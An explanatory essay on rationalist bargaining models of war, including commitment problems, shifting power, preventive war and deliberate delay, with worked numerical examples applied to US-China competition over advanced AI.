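# Bargaining under shifting power: why a rising state may delay a settlement, and what this implies for the United States and China in AI

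## Why states that could settle sometimes fight

In international relations theory, bargaining under shifting power involves two states that disagree over something both value, such as territory, terms of trade or the rules for a new technology, and that both expect their relative strength to change. The rising state is the one whose bargaining power is growing relative to its rival's. The other is the declining state, even if its own economy and army are also growing. A rising state that expects to be much stronger in, say, five years must decide whether to sign a deal its rival offers today.

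A rising state may delay a settlement because it can usually get better terms once it is stronger. Dong (2025), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations*, observes that states often stall talks on purpose while they build arms or look for allies. The rival may attack before the shift is complete, although it cannot always tell deliberate stalling from unavoidable delay. Whether a rising state benefits from waiting therefore depends on what its rival would do without a deal, and so on why states ever fight when they could settle.

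### The puzzle of costly war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states have less to divide after a war than before it. They could have agreed beforehand on whatever division the war produces and kept what the fighting destroyed. An essay from IGCC (2025), a research institute of the University of California, points out that if one side is sure to win, the other could give in at the start. If neither can win, they could negotiate before the killing. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) calls the question of why states sometimes fight anyway the inefficiency puzzle of war.

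Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that anyone explaining a war between rational governments has to show what kept them from a deal both would have preferred. Several familiar explanations fail to do this. The absence of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. It is also not enough to show that each side expected to gain more than it lost, because a bargain could have delivered the expected gain without the loss.

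In a simple model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with a probability of 60 per cent, B wins it otherwise, and each bears a cost of 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These values add up to only 0.8 because fighting consumes the other 0.2. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Both states are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than with fighting. In general, this bargaining range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two states' costs of fighting. Its width is the sum of those costs.

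In this model, Fearon measures the costs of war, such as casualties and money, relative to how much a state values the prize. A state that cares little about the dispute therefore has a high cost of war even if the war would do it little damage.

In the model, greater strength gives A a larger share but does not by itself make war more likely. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, but its width stays the same.

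Whether a state can credibly threaten war also depends on the status quo, the division that holds until the two sides agree on a new one. If A already has 0.6, neither side can gain by fighting. If A has only 0.4, its threat is credible because it expects 0.5 from war. B then does best to raise A's share to 0.5, which leaves B with 0.5 rather than the 0.3 it would expect from war. Powell shows more generally that when both sides know all the relevant facts, the satisfied state in this model always prefers conceding enough to satisfy its rival over fighting, however large the concession.

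Fearon's argument needs only three modest assumptions: each side has some true probability of winning, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. If leaders dislike risk, the range of deals both sides would accept is even wider, because they would give up something to avoid the gamble of war. But if such a deal always exists, wars never occur in the model as it stands, so explaining war requires finding what stops states from reaching a deal.

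### Private information

One standard explanation is private information, meaning that each government knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose A knows its own cost of war but not B's, which may be 0.1 or 0.3. B will concede up to 0.7 if its cost is 0.1 and up to 0.9 if its cost is 0.3. A can demand 0.7 and be certain to get it, or demand 0.9 and get either that or a war worth 0.5 to A. If A believes there is a 60 per cent chance that B's cost is 0.3, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. That is more than 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war, and both states are acting rationally.

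A learns nothing if B announces that it has little to lose from war, because a B with much to lose would announce the same thing in the hope of a smaller demand. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone does not explain war, and that states must also have a reason to mislead. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". More convincing signals, such as mobilising troops, are costly and can bring war closer.

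The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 90 per cent, B puts its own at 70 per cent, and war would cost each side 0.1. A will insist on at least 0.8 and B on at least 0.6, and no division of 1 can satisfy both. At these costs, no settlement is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without spoiling the plans on which its chances depended.

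Fearon counts disagreement about the balance of power as rational only when the two sides have different information. If analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts about a new weapon, he attributes this to the limits of human reasoning, an explanation he finds plausible but sets aside. It is hard to set aside for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but little about the algorithms that run in it.

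It is less clear how often private information leads to war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. But *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2008) shows that if the dissatisfied state is patient enough, offers and counteroffers can end in a late but peaceful agreement. A settlement can therefore be delayed even when neither side expects to grow stronger.

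Powell raises a different doubt about the explanation from private information. If ignorance causes war, learning should end it, but sometimes learning makes a state less willing to settle. As Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, it became less willing to accommodate him. Civil wars raise a similar difficulty. Powell reports in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a quarter of them last ten years or more, yet after a few years of fighting the two sides know each other's strength rather well. He does not claim to have refuted the private-information explanation, which may still account for the start of many conflicts, and he calls the turn away from it a research "bet".

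### The commitment problem

Powell favors an alternative explanation, the commitment problem. Two states may know everything about each other and agree on a deal that both prefer to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on a truce because there is no sheriff to enforce it.

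In the same model, a first-strike advantage can leave no deal that would keep both sides from attacking. Suppose that striking first raises A's chance of winning from 60 to 75 per cent, while a first strike by B cuts it to 45 per cent. To keep A from attacking, a deal must give it at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. To keep B from attacking, a deal must give A no more than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No division meets both conditions, even though both sides would prefer any division between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war in which they attack at the same time. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common, since the governments of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other causes of war more likely to prevent a deal.

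A concession can create a commitment problem too. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, and one of their main reasons was that they feared he would use the new position to press for more. The two countries went to war over territory of little value in itself. The same problem can arise when a state is growing stronger over time, because it cannot easily bind itself today not to raise its demands later.

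Better intelligence and franker talks may resolve a dispute caused by private information, but they don't help the gunslingers, who already understand each other perfectly. The gunslingers face no penalty for breaking a truce, and AI might remove that penalty between states too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a state whose lead in AI becomes so decisive that no coalition could punish it for abandoning its treaties. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes a less bleak view of American promises in such a case, because rivals who are uncertain about the future may need less reassurance than rivals who are sure of the worst.

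Some disputes seem to concern things that nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy place. Fearon treated indivisibility as a third possible explanation of war, but an unconvincing one, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell argued that it is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and B draw lots for the prize, with a 60 per cent chance for A. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 and 0.3, so both prefer the lottery. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting is still worth 0.3 to it. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a lawsuit but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway. Most later theorists therefore need only two explanations, and the claim that only one state can lead in AI does not add a third.

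### Lasting and renegotiated settlements

Whether to sign a deal depends partly on how long it will hold. In a renegotiated settlement, the two sides divide the benefits of the present period and bargain again in the next, when the terms can change to reflect the new balance of power. In a lasting settlement, they intend the terms to hold after power has shifted.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 60 per cent today, and both sides expect it to be 80 per cent in five years. B offers A a share of 0.6. If the two sides will renegotiate, A loses nothing by signing, because in five years the bargaining range will be 0.7 to 0.9 and A can ask for a share within it. If the settlement is to last, A gives up at least 0.1 in every period after the shift. A might therefore accept the offer if it can be renegotiated and refuse it if it is to last. B prefers a lasting settlement, because only that protects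 it from its decline. But calling a treaty permanent does not make it last. In Powell's models, states can commit themselves to a division of today's benefits but not of tomorrow's. In five years A could get more by fighting than the treaty gives it, so unless something makes A keep its word, B has in effect signed a deal that will be renegotiated.

Duration makes bargaining harder even where power stays the same. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, studies two states that can choose between only two agreements, one worth x to the first state and the other worth only y. Each holds out for its favourite, and each pays a cost, c<sub>1</sub> or c<sub>2</sub>, for every year without agreement. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

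(x − y) / (r × [1 + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> − (x − y)]),

where r is the rate at which they discount the future. With x = 1, y = 0, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average delay is one year. At 5 per cent it is two. Governments that care more about the future have more to win from the better agreement and lose less by waiting for it. For a similar reason, they should agree faster on a deal that will matter only briefly. A long horizon does make agreements easier to enforce, as older theories of cooperation held, but it also makes them harder to reach.

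This result depends on there being only two possible agreements. Fearon finds that theory gives no clear answer when the parties can propose any compromise, but he cites many case studies of talks on arms, trade and finance in which settling who would give way was at least as big an obstacle as the fear of cheating. He recognises that this evidence is biased. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over a deal they expect nobody to keep, so the worst commitment problems may leave no negotiations to study.

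### What power and a settlement could mean in AI

Much of the advantage from advanced AI would be leverage short of war, though Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. In Fearon's 1998 model, the more powerful state is the one that loses less when there is no agreement, so a lead in AI counts as power if it lets a government live comfortably without a deal. A settlement could limit development on both sides. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China would both prefer that nobody build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if there is a real chance that it would bring war or escape control. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discuss common technical standards, transparency and sharing technology,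 but doubt that traditional arms control would work. Civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to each side's military and economic secrets. The two governments could also bargain over access to advanced chips, which supply most of the computing power, or compute, for training and running AI. But chips are more like the Finnish islands than like money, because the side that receives them may then be able to ask for more.

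## What changes when one side is growing stronger

A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but it cannot easily promise the same terms later. Fearon and Powell built models of when this difficulty leads to war. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) uses a version with only two periods, which a reader can follow with simple arithmetic.

### The two-period model

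A is the rising state and B the declining one. In each of two periods, they have a prize worth 1 to divide. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. If B accepts in the first period, each side receives its share for that period, and A makes a new proposal in the second. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in the current period and in any period that remains, and the war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. Both states know all this, including how fast A's strength will grow, and both value the two periods equally.

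Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 40 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent in the second. What B will accept in the first period depends on what it expects in the second, so the calculation starts with the second period. B then has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it. A therefore offers B 0.2 and keeps 0.8.

In the first period B still has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and victory would bring it both prizes, so war is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to B. If B keeps the peace, it will get only 0.2 later, so it wants at least 0.9 now. A can offer that much because the first prize is worth 1. A offers 0.9, B accepts, and the two states stay at peace. A ends with 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, more than the 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 that war would have been worth to it.

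Suppose instead that A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent. In the second period war will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A will keep everything. Even if A gives up the entire first prize, B ends with 1.0. B can expect 1.1 from fighting now, so it attacks.

| A's later chance of winning | B's value of war now | B's share in the second period | The most B can get in peace | Outcome | A's total |
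|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no shift) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Peace | 0.9 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Peace | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Peace, barely | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 | War | 0.7 |

As long as there is peace, A gets a total of 0.9 whether or not it grows stronger. B can always secure 1.1 by fighting at once, so A has to match that. The more A will take in the second period, the more it must give B in the first, so its growth only means that it gets more of its share later.

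A also has reason to keep the peace, because war would destroy 0.2 and A, which makes the offers, keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Powell emphasises that a state in this position always wants to buy its rival off. In the case that ends in war, A cannot offer enough, because it can give away no more than today's whole prize. Powell likens this to a shortage of cash. If A could borrow 0.1 from a third country, it could give B 1.1 in the first period, repay the loan out of the second prize and end with 0.9. He mentions capital markets and foreign aid as possible sources.

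### How much growth is too much

Let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be A's chances of winning in the two periods, and c the cost of war to B. War now is worth 2(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) − c to B. The best that peace can offer it is the whole first prize plus the value of fighting in the second period, or 1 + (1 − p<sub>2</sub> − c). B attacks if

2(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) − c > 1 + (1 − p<sub>2</sub> − c),

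and this simplifies to

p<sub>2</sub> > 2p<sub>1</sub>.

War follows when A's later chance of winning is more than twice its earlier one. If A starts at 40 per cent, war follows if its later chance is above 80 per cent. The cost of war does not affect this threshold. A higher cost makes B more reluctant to fight now, but it would make B equally reluctant to fight later, and A would use that to demand more in the second period.

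Oddly, the formula implies that a small shift in power can lead to war when A starts out weak, while a much larger one may not when the sides start out even. If A's chance of winning a war rises from 10 to 25 per cent, B attacks, although A would still be much the weaker side. War now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to B, and peace at most 1 + 0.75 − 0.1 = 1.65. But if A starts at 50 per cent, B does not attack even if A is going to become invincible. B then expects only 0.9 from war, and A can give it that much from the first period's prize. A very strong B expects to win nearly everything in both periods, so even the whole of the first prize may not make up for what it would lose in the second. With a war cost of 0.1, no shift leads to war if A starts at 45 per cent or higher.

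The limit also depends on how much the two states care about the future. If they value the second period at a fraction δ of the first, Chadefaux finds that B attacks when

p<sub>2</sub> > p<sub>1</sub>(1 + δ)/δ + c(1 − δ)/δ.

When δ is lower, B cares less about the future and has less reason to fight over it. With δ at 0.9, the limit for an A that starts at 40 per cent rises from 80 to about 86 per cent. At 0.8, B does not attack however strong A will become, because war is then worth less to B than today's prize.

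These limits are high partly because the model ends so soon. In Fearon's own version the two states go on dividing a prize for ever, and A's chance of winning rises once and then stays where it is. B attacks if

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>.

With δ at 0.9 and a one-time loss of 0.1 from war, a rise in A's chance of winning from 40 to 45 per cent is enough to make B prefer war. A can still hand over only one period's prize before the shift, but B would get worse terms in every period after it. The loss from war is also small compared with an endless series of prizes. The size of a dangerous shift therefore depends on how long the consequences last and how much a war would destroy.

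### A promise the rising state would like to make

The rising state is also worse off because it is free to change the terms later. When A's chance goes from 40 to 90 per cent, the two states fight and A ends with 0.7. If A could commit to a lasting settlement that gave B 0.55 in each period, B would get 1.1 in total, as much as it expects from war. A would get 0.45 in each period, or 0.9 in total, which is 0.2 more than it gets from fighting.

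When A's chance rises only to 70 per cent, a lasting settlement is worth 0.9 to A, the same as renegotiating. A state that refuses a lasting deal to keep its future gains may therefore end up no better off, because if B knows those gains are coming and is ready to fight, it will demand compensation for them in advance. A lasting deal on fixed terms looks worse to a rising state if it compares only the second period, when it could have asked for more.

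B has no reason to believe A's promise. In the second period, the lasting settlement would give A 0.45, while fighting would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to A. B can foresee that A would gain by fighting then, so B attacks while its own chances are still good.

Fearon points out that B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit itself to fight in the second period rather than accept much worse terms, A could not exploit its new strength, and B would have no need to attack in the first. B needs a total of 1.1 over the two periods and can have the whole prize in the first, so A would only have to believe that B would fight in the second unless it got a share of 0.1. A would rather concede that share and keep 0.9 than fight a war worth 0.8 to it. But once the second period comes, fighting is worth nothing to B, so it would do better to accept any share A offered, however small.

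A state that cannot make a believable promise may use a wasteful policy instead. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) applies the model to a rising and a declining power that could fight a trade war. The rising power could remove a trade barrier that makes both of them poorer. But removing it would also make winning a trade war more valuable, which might tempt the declining power to start one before the balance shifts. The rising power may therefore keep the barrier.

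The same reasoning applies to the case above that led to war. If waste of this kind cuts the second prize from 1 to 0.8, whoever holds it, war in the first period is worth 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.1 = 0.98 to B. A can give B that much of the first prize, keep the remaining 0.02 and take the whole 0.8 later. It ends with 0.82, which is less than the 0.9 it would get if B could trust it but more than the 0.7 it would get from war. A might do better still by limiting its own growth. In Chadefaux's model, no shift leads to war if the two states can also bargain over the sources of their power.

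### Fear of a bad peace

Fearon concludes that if the declining state, B, attacks in this model, it does so because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, rather than a later attack by the rising state, A. A has no plan to fight in the second period. It will ask for more, and B will give in. Fearon gives the Gulf War as an example. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, it might have gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia. It would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to put pressure on a country that depended on imports. Anyone could foresee this without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions, because fewer competing sellers usually mean higher prices.

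Many older theories trace wars to mistrust. Each state is unsure what the other wants, so it arms itself for safety, which alarms the other. In Fearon's model, as with the gunslingers, B knows exactly what A wants, including that A would like to avoid a war. The two sides also agree about the balance of power and how it will change. This agreement helps to cause the war, because B would have accepted a smaller offer if it had expected no shift.

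Fearon finds some of this reasoning in the decisions of 1914. German leaders believed that Russia's army was growing dangerously fast. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have supported the Balkan Slavs more boldly, and Austrian leaders feared that this would break up their empire from within. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid being attacked, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to adopt a bolder policy because Austria would have had to tolerate it.

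The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped when the crisis began that Russia would back down, so they did not set out to fight it before it grew stronger. But he thinks fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war, and that misjudgements of what the other governments would do then added to the danger.

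### When bargaining cannot help

The result of the two-period model depends on the rising state, A, making all the offers. If B made the offer in the second period, when A's chance of winning has risen to 90 per cent, it would have to give A 0.8, the value to A of fighting, but could keep 0.2. Peace would then be worth up to 1.2 to B, more than the 1.1 it expects from war, so the shift from 40 to 90 per cent would no longer lead B to attack.

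Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, looked for a condition under which war follows whatever bargaining procedure the two states use. Let M<sub>A</sub>(t) and M<sub>B</sub>(t) be the amounts that each state can secure for itself from period t onwards, by fighting if necessary. Let V be the value of everything there is to divide from that period on. The two states cannot stay at peace throughout if every peaceful path includes a point at which

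δM<sub>A</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>A</sub>(t) > V − [M<sub>A</sub>(t) + M<sub>B</sub>(t)].

The left side is the increase, from one period to the next, in what the rising state can secure. The right side is what peace saves, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two states could get by fighting. War is therefore certain when the shift in a single period is larger than the savings from peace. In Powell's other version of the condition, what B can secure today and what A can secure tomorrow add up to more than there is to divide, so no agreement can satisfy both claims.

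In the example where A's chance of winning rose from 40 to 90 per cent, A could secure 0.7 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. This increase of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.2 that peace saves, so Powell's condition does not hold, and war occurs only because A makes the offers. If A's chance instead rises from 30 to 90 per cent, A can secure 0.5 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, and the increase of 0.3 is larger than what peace saves. B can secure 1.3 by fighting at once, and A can secure 0.8 later. Peace would have to give them both amounts, a total of 2.1, but the two prizes together are worth only 2. B therefore attacks even if it will be the one to make the offers.

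Powell also applies the condition to a long-running dispute in which war destroys a fixed share d of all future benefits. If both states are very patient, they are sure to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the increase has to be more than 25 points. The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift that two states can survive in peace.

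The same condition covers first-strike advantages. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. In the earlier first-strike example, the shift is 30 points and peace saves only 0.2. A concession can have a similar effect if it suddenly makes the other side much stronger. Powell therefore treats all three problems as cases of one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

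### Are shifts ever that large?

In a model from Powell's 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, the rising state's chance of winning grows by the same amount in each of several periods, and patient states are sure to fight if that amount exceeds the average cost of war to the two sides together. Powell thought that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to meet this condition, although he recognised how hard it is to put realistic numbers into such a simple model. He also noted that a country whose economy falls behind can offset at least part of its loss of power by spending more of its income on arms.

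Powell's strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where a single election can transfer control of a legislature. A party that expects to lose its majority soon has a reason to tie the hands of its successors, even if it loses something by doing so. It can do this by letting the governor veto single items in a budget. Rui de Figueiredo tested this argument and found support for it. Powell admits that we can learn little from such findings about countries with weak institutions, where no vote or rule decides who holds power. He also cites Fearon and David Laitin, who studied 30 civil wars and found that they tended to end when foreign support for one side changed. Gaining or losing an ally can change the balance between two enemies much faster than growth can.

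Governments can also cause a sudden shift in power by their own decisions, so growth rates alone are a poor guide to which countries pose a threat. The Political Violence at a Glance blog post *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The Japanese and German economies were growing fast relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran's economy was, if anything, declining relative to the American one, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have protected the country from an American invasion for the first time.

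It is hard to test how often such shifts cause wars because the theory concerns what leaders expect, while most data describe the power states already have. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as the main obstacle to statistical work on the question. A record of observed power would omit shifts that leaders foresaw and prevented, as well as shifts they feared but that never came.

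### Slow shifts that add up

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) shows that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause a preventive war if they persist. A slow rise can seem harmless under Powell's condition, which compares one period with the next, whereas Krainin studies shifts that take any number of periods. His result brings the bargaining models closer to power transition theory, an older school that traces major wars to long-term changes in the relative strength of states.

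Small yearly shifts in power can add up to a large one. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of all future benefits and that A's chance of winning rises from 30 to 80 per cent in ten yearly steps of five points. Together, the steps add 0.4 to the share that A can secure, twice the 0.2 that peace saves. But each step adds only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so Powell's condition does not predict war in any single year.

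But B can look ten years ahead. Suppose both states value each year 2 per cent less than the one before, and all benefits from now on add up to 1. By fighting now, B can secure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. In peace, B can at best get the whole prize for ten years and then whatever A cannot take by force. The first ten years are worth 0.183, and everything after them 0.817. By then A will be able to secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of what remains by fighting, which leaves B at most 0.36 × 0.817 = 0.294. Even if A took nothing for a decade, which is unrealistic, peace would give B at most 0.183 + 0.294 = 0.477, so B prefers war.

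The outcome depends on the discount rate. If the two states valued each year 5 per cent less than the one before, the first decade would count for more and B could in principle get up to 0.62 in peace, so war would no longer be certain. A slow rise is therefore most dangerous between governments that plan far ahead.

Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. This can happen if the rise is slow at first and fast later. Suppose that there are three periods and that A's chance of winning is 40 per cent in the first two and 90 per cent in the third. B will attack in the second period, just before the jump, for the same reason as in the two-period model. Accepting 0.6 in the first period and fighting in the second is worth 0.6 + 1.1 = 1.7 to B, the same as fighting at once. If both states care even slightly more about the present than the future, they prefer to put off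 the costs of war. A few years of successful agreements therefore do not prove that a declining state has accepted its decline, since it may be waiting to fight until just before its rival's rise speeds up.

### When waiting pays

A rising state has little to gain by waiting if its rival sees the shift and is ready to fight over it. In the earlier case, A's chance of winning a war rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If the status quo divides the prize evenly, A might refuse to sign anything in the first period and plan to demand 0.8 in the second. B would get 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 by accepting this, but it can expect 1.1 from war, so it attacks. A can then expect only 0.7, although it could have had 0.9 by offering B most of the first period's prize at once.

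A does gain by waiting if B will defend itself but will not start a war. In the first period, A gets 0.5 under the status quo. In the second, it can credibly threaten to fight, because war is worth 0.6 to it and the status quo only 0.5. B then concedes 0.8 rather than fight for an expected 0.2. A's total is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, compared with 1.0 from a lasting settlement on even terms.

A also gains from waiting, though a little less, if B is willing to fight but does not notice that A is growing stronger. Because B expects the odds to stay at 40 to 60, it expects a share of 0.5 in the second period. An even split in the first period would then bring B's total to 1.0, while war is worth 1.1, so B would attack even though it suspects no shift. To prevent this, A must let B have 0.6 in the first period. A keeps 0.4, takes 0.8 once it is stronger, and ends with 1.2. B expected a total of 1.1 but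 ends with 0.8.

A rising state that waits is therefore betting that its rival has not noticed the shift or is reluctant to fight. If A offers only 0.6 and B has noticed, B attacks and A ends with 0.7. If B is willing to fight, A does better to offer the full 0.9 at once unless it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B has not noticed.

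## The case for waiting

A rising state would give up some of its future gains by making a lasting settlement today, so it could keep talking and sign later. It loses little by talking, and a rival that still hopes for a deal has less reason to fight. If the rising state never gains the extra strength, it can usually still settle on about the terms it could have had at the start.

Anyone who recommends waiting has to explain why the rival would not attack first. One explanation is that talks often drag on for innocent reasons, so the rival cannot be sure a delay is deliberate.

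### Deliberate and accidental delay

*The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 article, builds a two-stage model on this idea. State A is either rising, meaning it will grow stronger if it gains time, or static, meaning it will not. A knows which it is, but State B knows only how likely each is.

A first decides whether to stall. If it does not, something else may still delay the talks, with probability α. When Russia and China negotiated the 1689 Treaty of Nerchinsk, for example, communication across the Amur took two years. More recently, opposition in Congress delayed American trade agreements with Panama, Colombia and South Korea. Whatever the cause of a delay, B must choose between fighting at once and waiting. If it waits, the status quo holds for the first stage. In the second stage, B learns A's type and makes an offer, which A can accept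 or reject by going to war. If nothing delays the talks, B makes an offer in the first stage too.

A rising state A becomes stronger only if the settlement is delayed, so settling promptly stops its rise. Dong finds that the results still hold if a prompt settlement leaves some chance of a rise, as long as that chance is not too high. But if A were going to grow just as fast after signing, it would have no reason to stall, because it could take a better share now and ask for more later.

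To find how large a shift B would fight over, suppose that the status quo gives A 0.3 and B 0.7, and that fighting at once is worth 0.4 to B. The model gives the first stage a weight of 1 − δ and the second a weight of δ. Let δ be 0.5, so that the two count equally, and let w be what war will be worth to A once it is stronger. In the second stage B will have to offer A a share of w and can keep 1 − w. A static A dislikes the status quo and wants to settle quickly, so if B knows that a delay is deliberate, it can infer that A is rising. Waiting is then worth

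0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (1 − w) = 0.85 − 0.5w

to B. This is less than the 0.4 it can get by fighting if w is above 0.9. In general, B fights if

w > [1 − w<sub>B</sub> − (1 − δ)q] / δ,

where w<sub>B</sub> is what war is worth to B and q is A's share under the status quo. The condition is essentially Fearon's, and here too the limit falls as governments care more about the future. With δ at 0.8 it is 0.675, and if war is also worth 0.5 to B rather than 0.4, it is 0.55.

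Those last values come from Dong's illustration, in which war now is worth 0.35 to A. If A is rising and a delay would increase that value to 0.75, well above the limit, the two sides' totals are as follows.

| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt settlement | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Delay, and B fights | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Delay, B waits, A is static | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Delay, B waits, A is rising | 0.66 | 0.34 |

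A, the rising state, nearly doubles its total if it stalls and B waits. If B attacks, A gets 0.35, the same as from a settlement, so it loses nothing by stalling. This overstates the safety of waiting, because it depends on B making every offer and never conceding more than A could get by fighting. If B offered 0.45 for a prompt settlement, A could lose 0.10 by stalling, and would do better to stall only if it thought the chance that B would wait was about one in three or higher.

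### What the rival believes

B gets 0.5 by fighting. Waiting gives it 0.66 if A is static and 0.34 if A is rising, so B will wait as long as it thinks A is more likely to be static than rising.

Suppose first that B can always see why the talks have stalled, and that accidents hold them up 45 per cent of the time. If B starts out more than 50 per cent sure that A is rising, it fights after any delay, because even an accident would give A the time it needs. If B is less sure, it tolerates accidents but answers a deliberate delay with war 55 per cent of the time. This is just enough to remove A's reason to stall, because A would get away with stalling 45 per cent of the time, no more often than an accident would have delayed the talks anyway.

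If B cannot see what caused a delay, a rising A can hide its stalling. When B's suspicion is low, a rising A always stalls and a static A never does, but B knows that a static A's talks may still be held up for other reasons, here with a 45 per cent chance. If B initially sees a 20 per cent chance that A is rising, a delay raises that estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45), or 36 per cent. B waits, and a rising A completes its rise in peace. If B had started at 40 per cent, the delay would raise its estimate to 60 per cent and B would fight. The dividing line between waiting and fighting is a starting estimate of 31 per cent.

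B's response therefore depends on its starting belief. If that belief is below 31 per cent, a rising state can count on completing its rise, whereas it would have needed a lucky accident if B had been fully informed. Between 31 and 50 per cent, B attacks after delays that it would have tolerated had it known they were accidental, so it may attack a static state that was merely unlucky. Dong concludes in the published article that uncertainty about the cause of a delay can either lower or raise the risk of war.

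A deliberate delay is also harder to pass off as an accident where accidents are rare. If only 10 per cent of talks stalled by accident, B would fight after a delay whenever its starting belief was above 9 per cent. Governments that can telephone each other have fewer innocent explanations for delay than those that waited two years for an answer. A rising state can also try to keep its rival's suspicions low from the start, as Deng Xiaoping did by advising China to hide its strength.

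### Repeated delay

An excuse for delay becomes less convincing each time a government uses it. Dong extends the model to an unlimited number of periods. In each period, a rising A completes its rise with probability γ. Each new delay makes B more suspicious that A is rising, but B becomes slightly less suspicious each period that A has still not become stronger. Together, these effects multiply the odds that A is rising by (1 − γ)/α each period, so B's suspicion grows as long as α + γ < 1.

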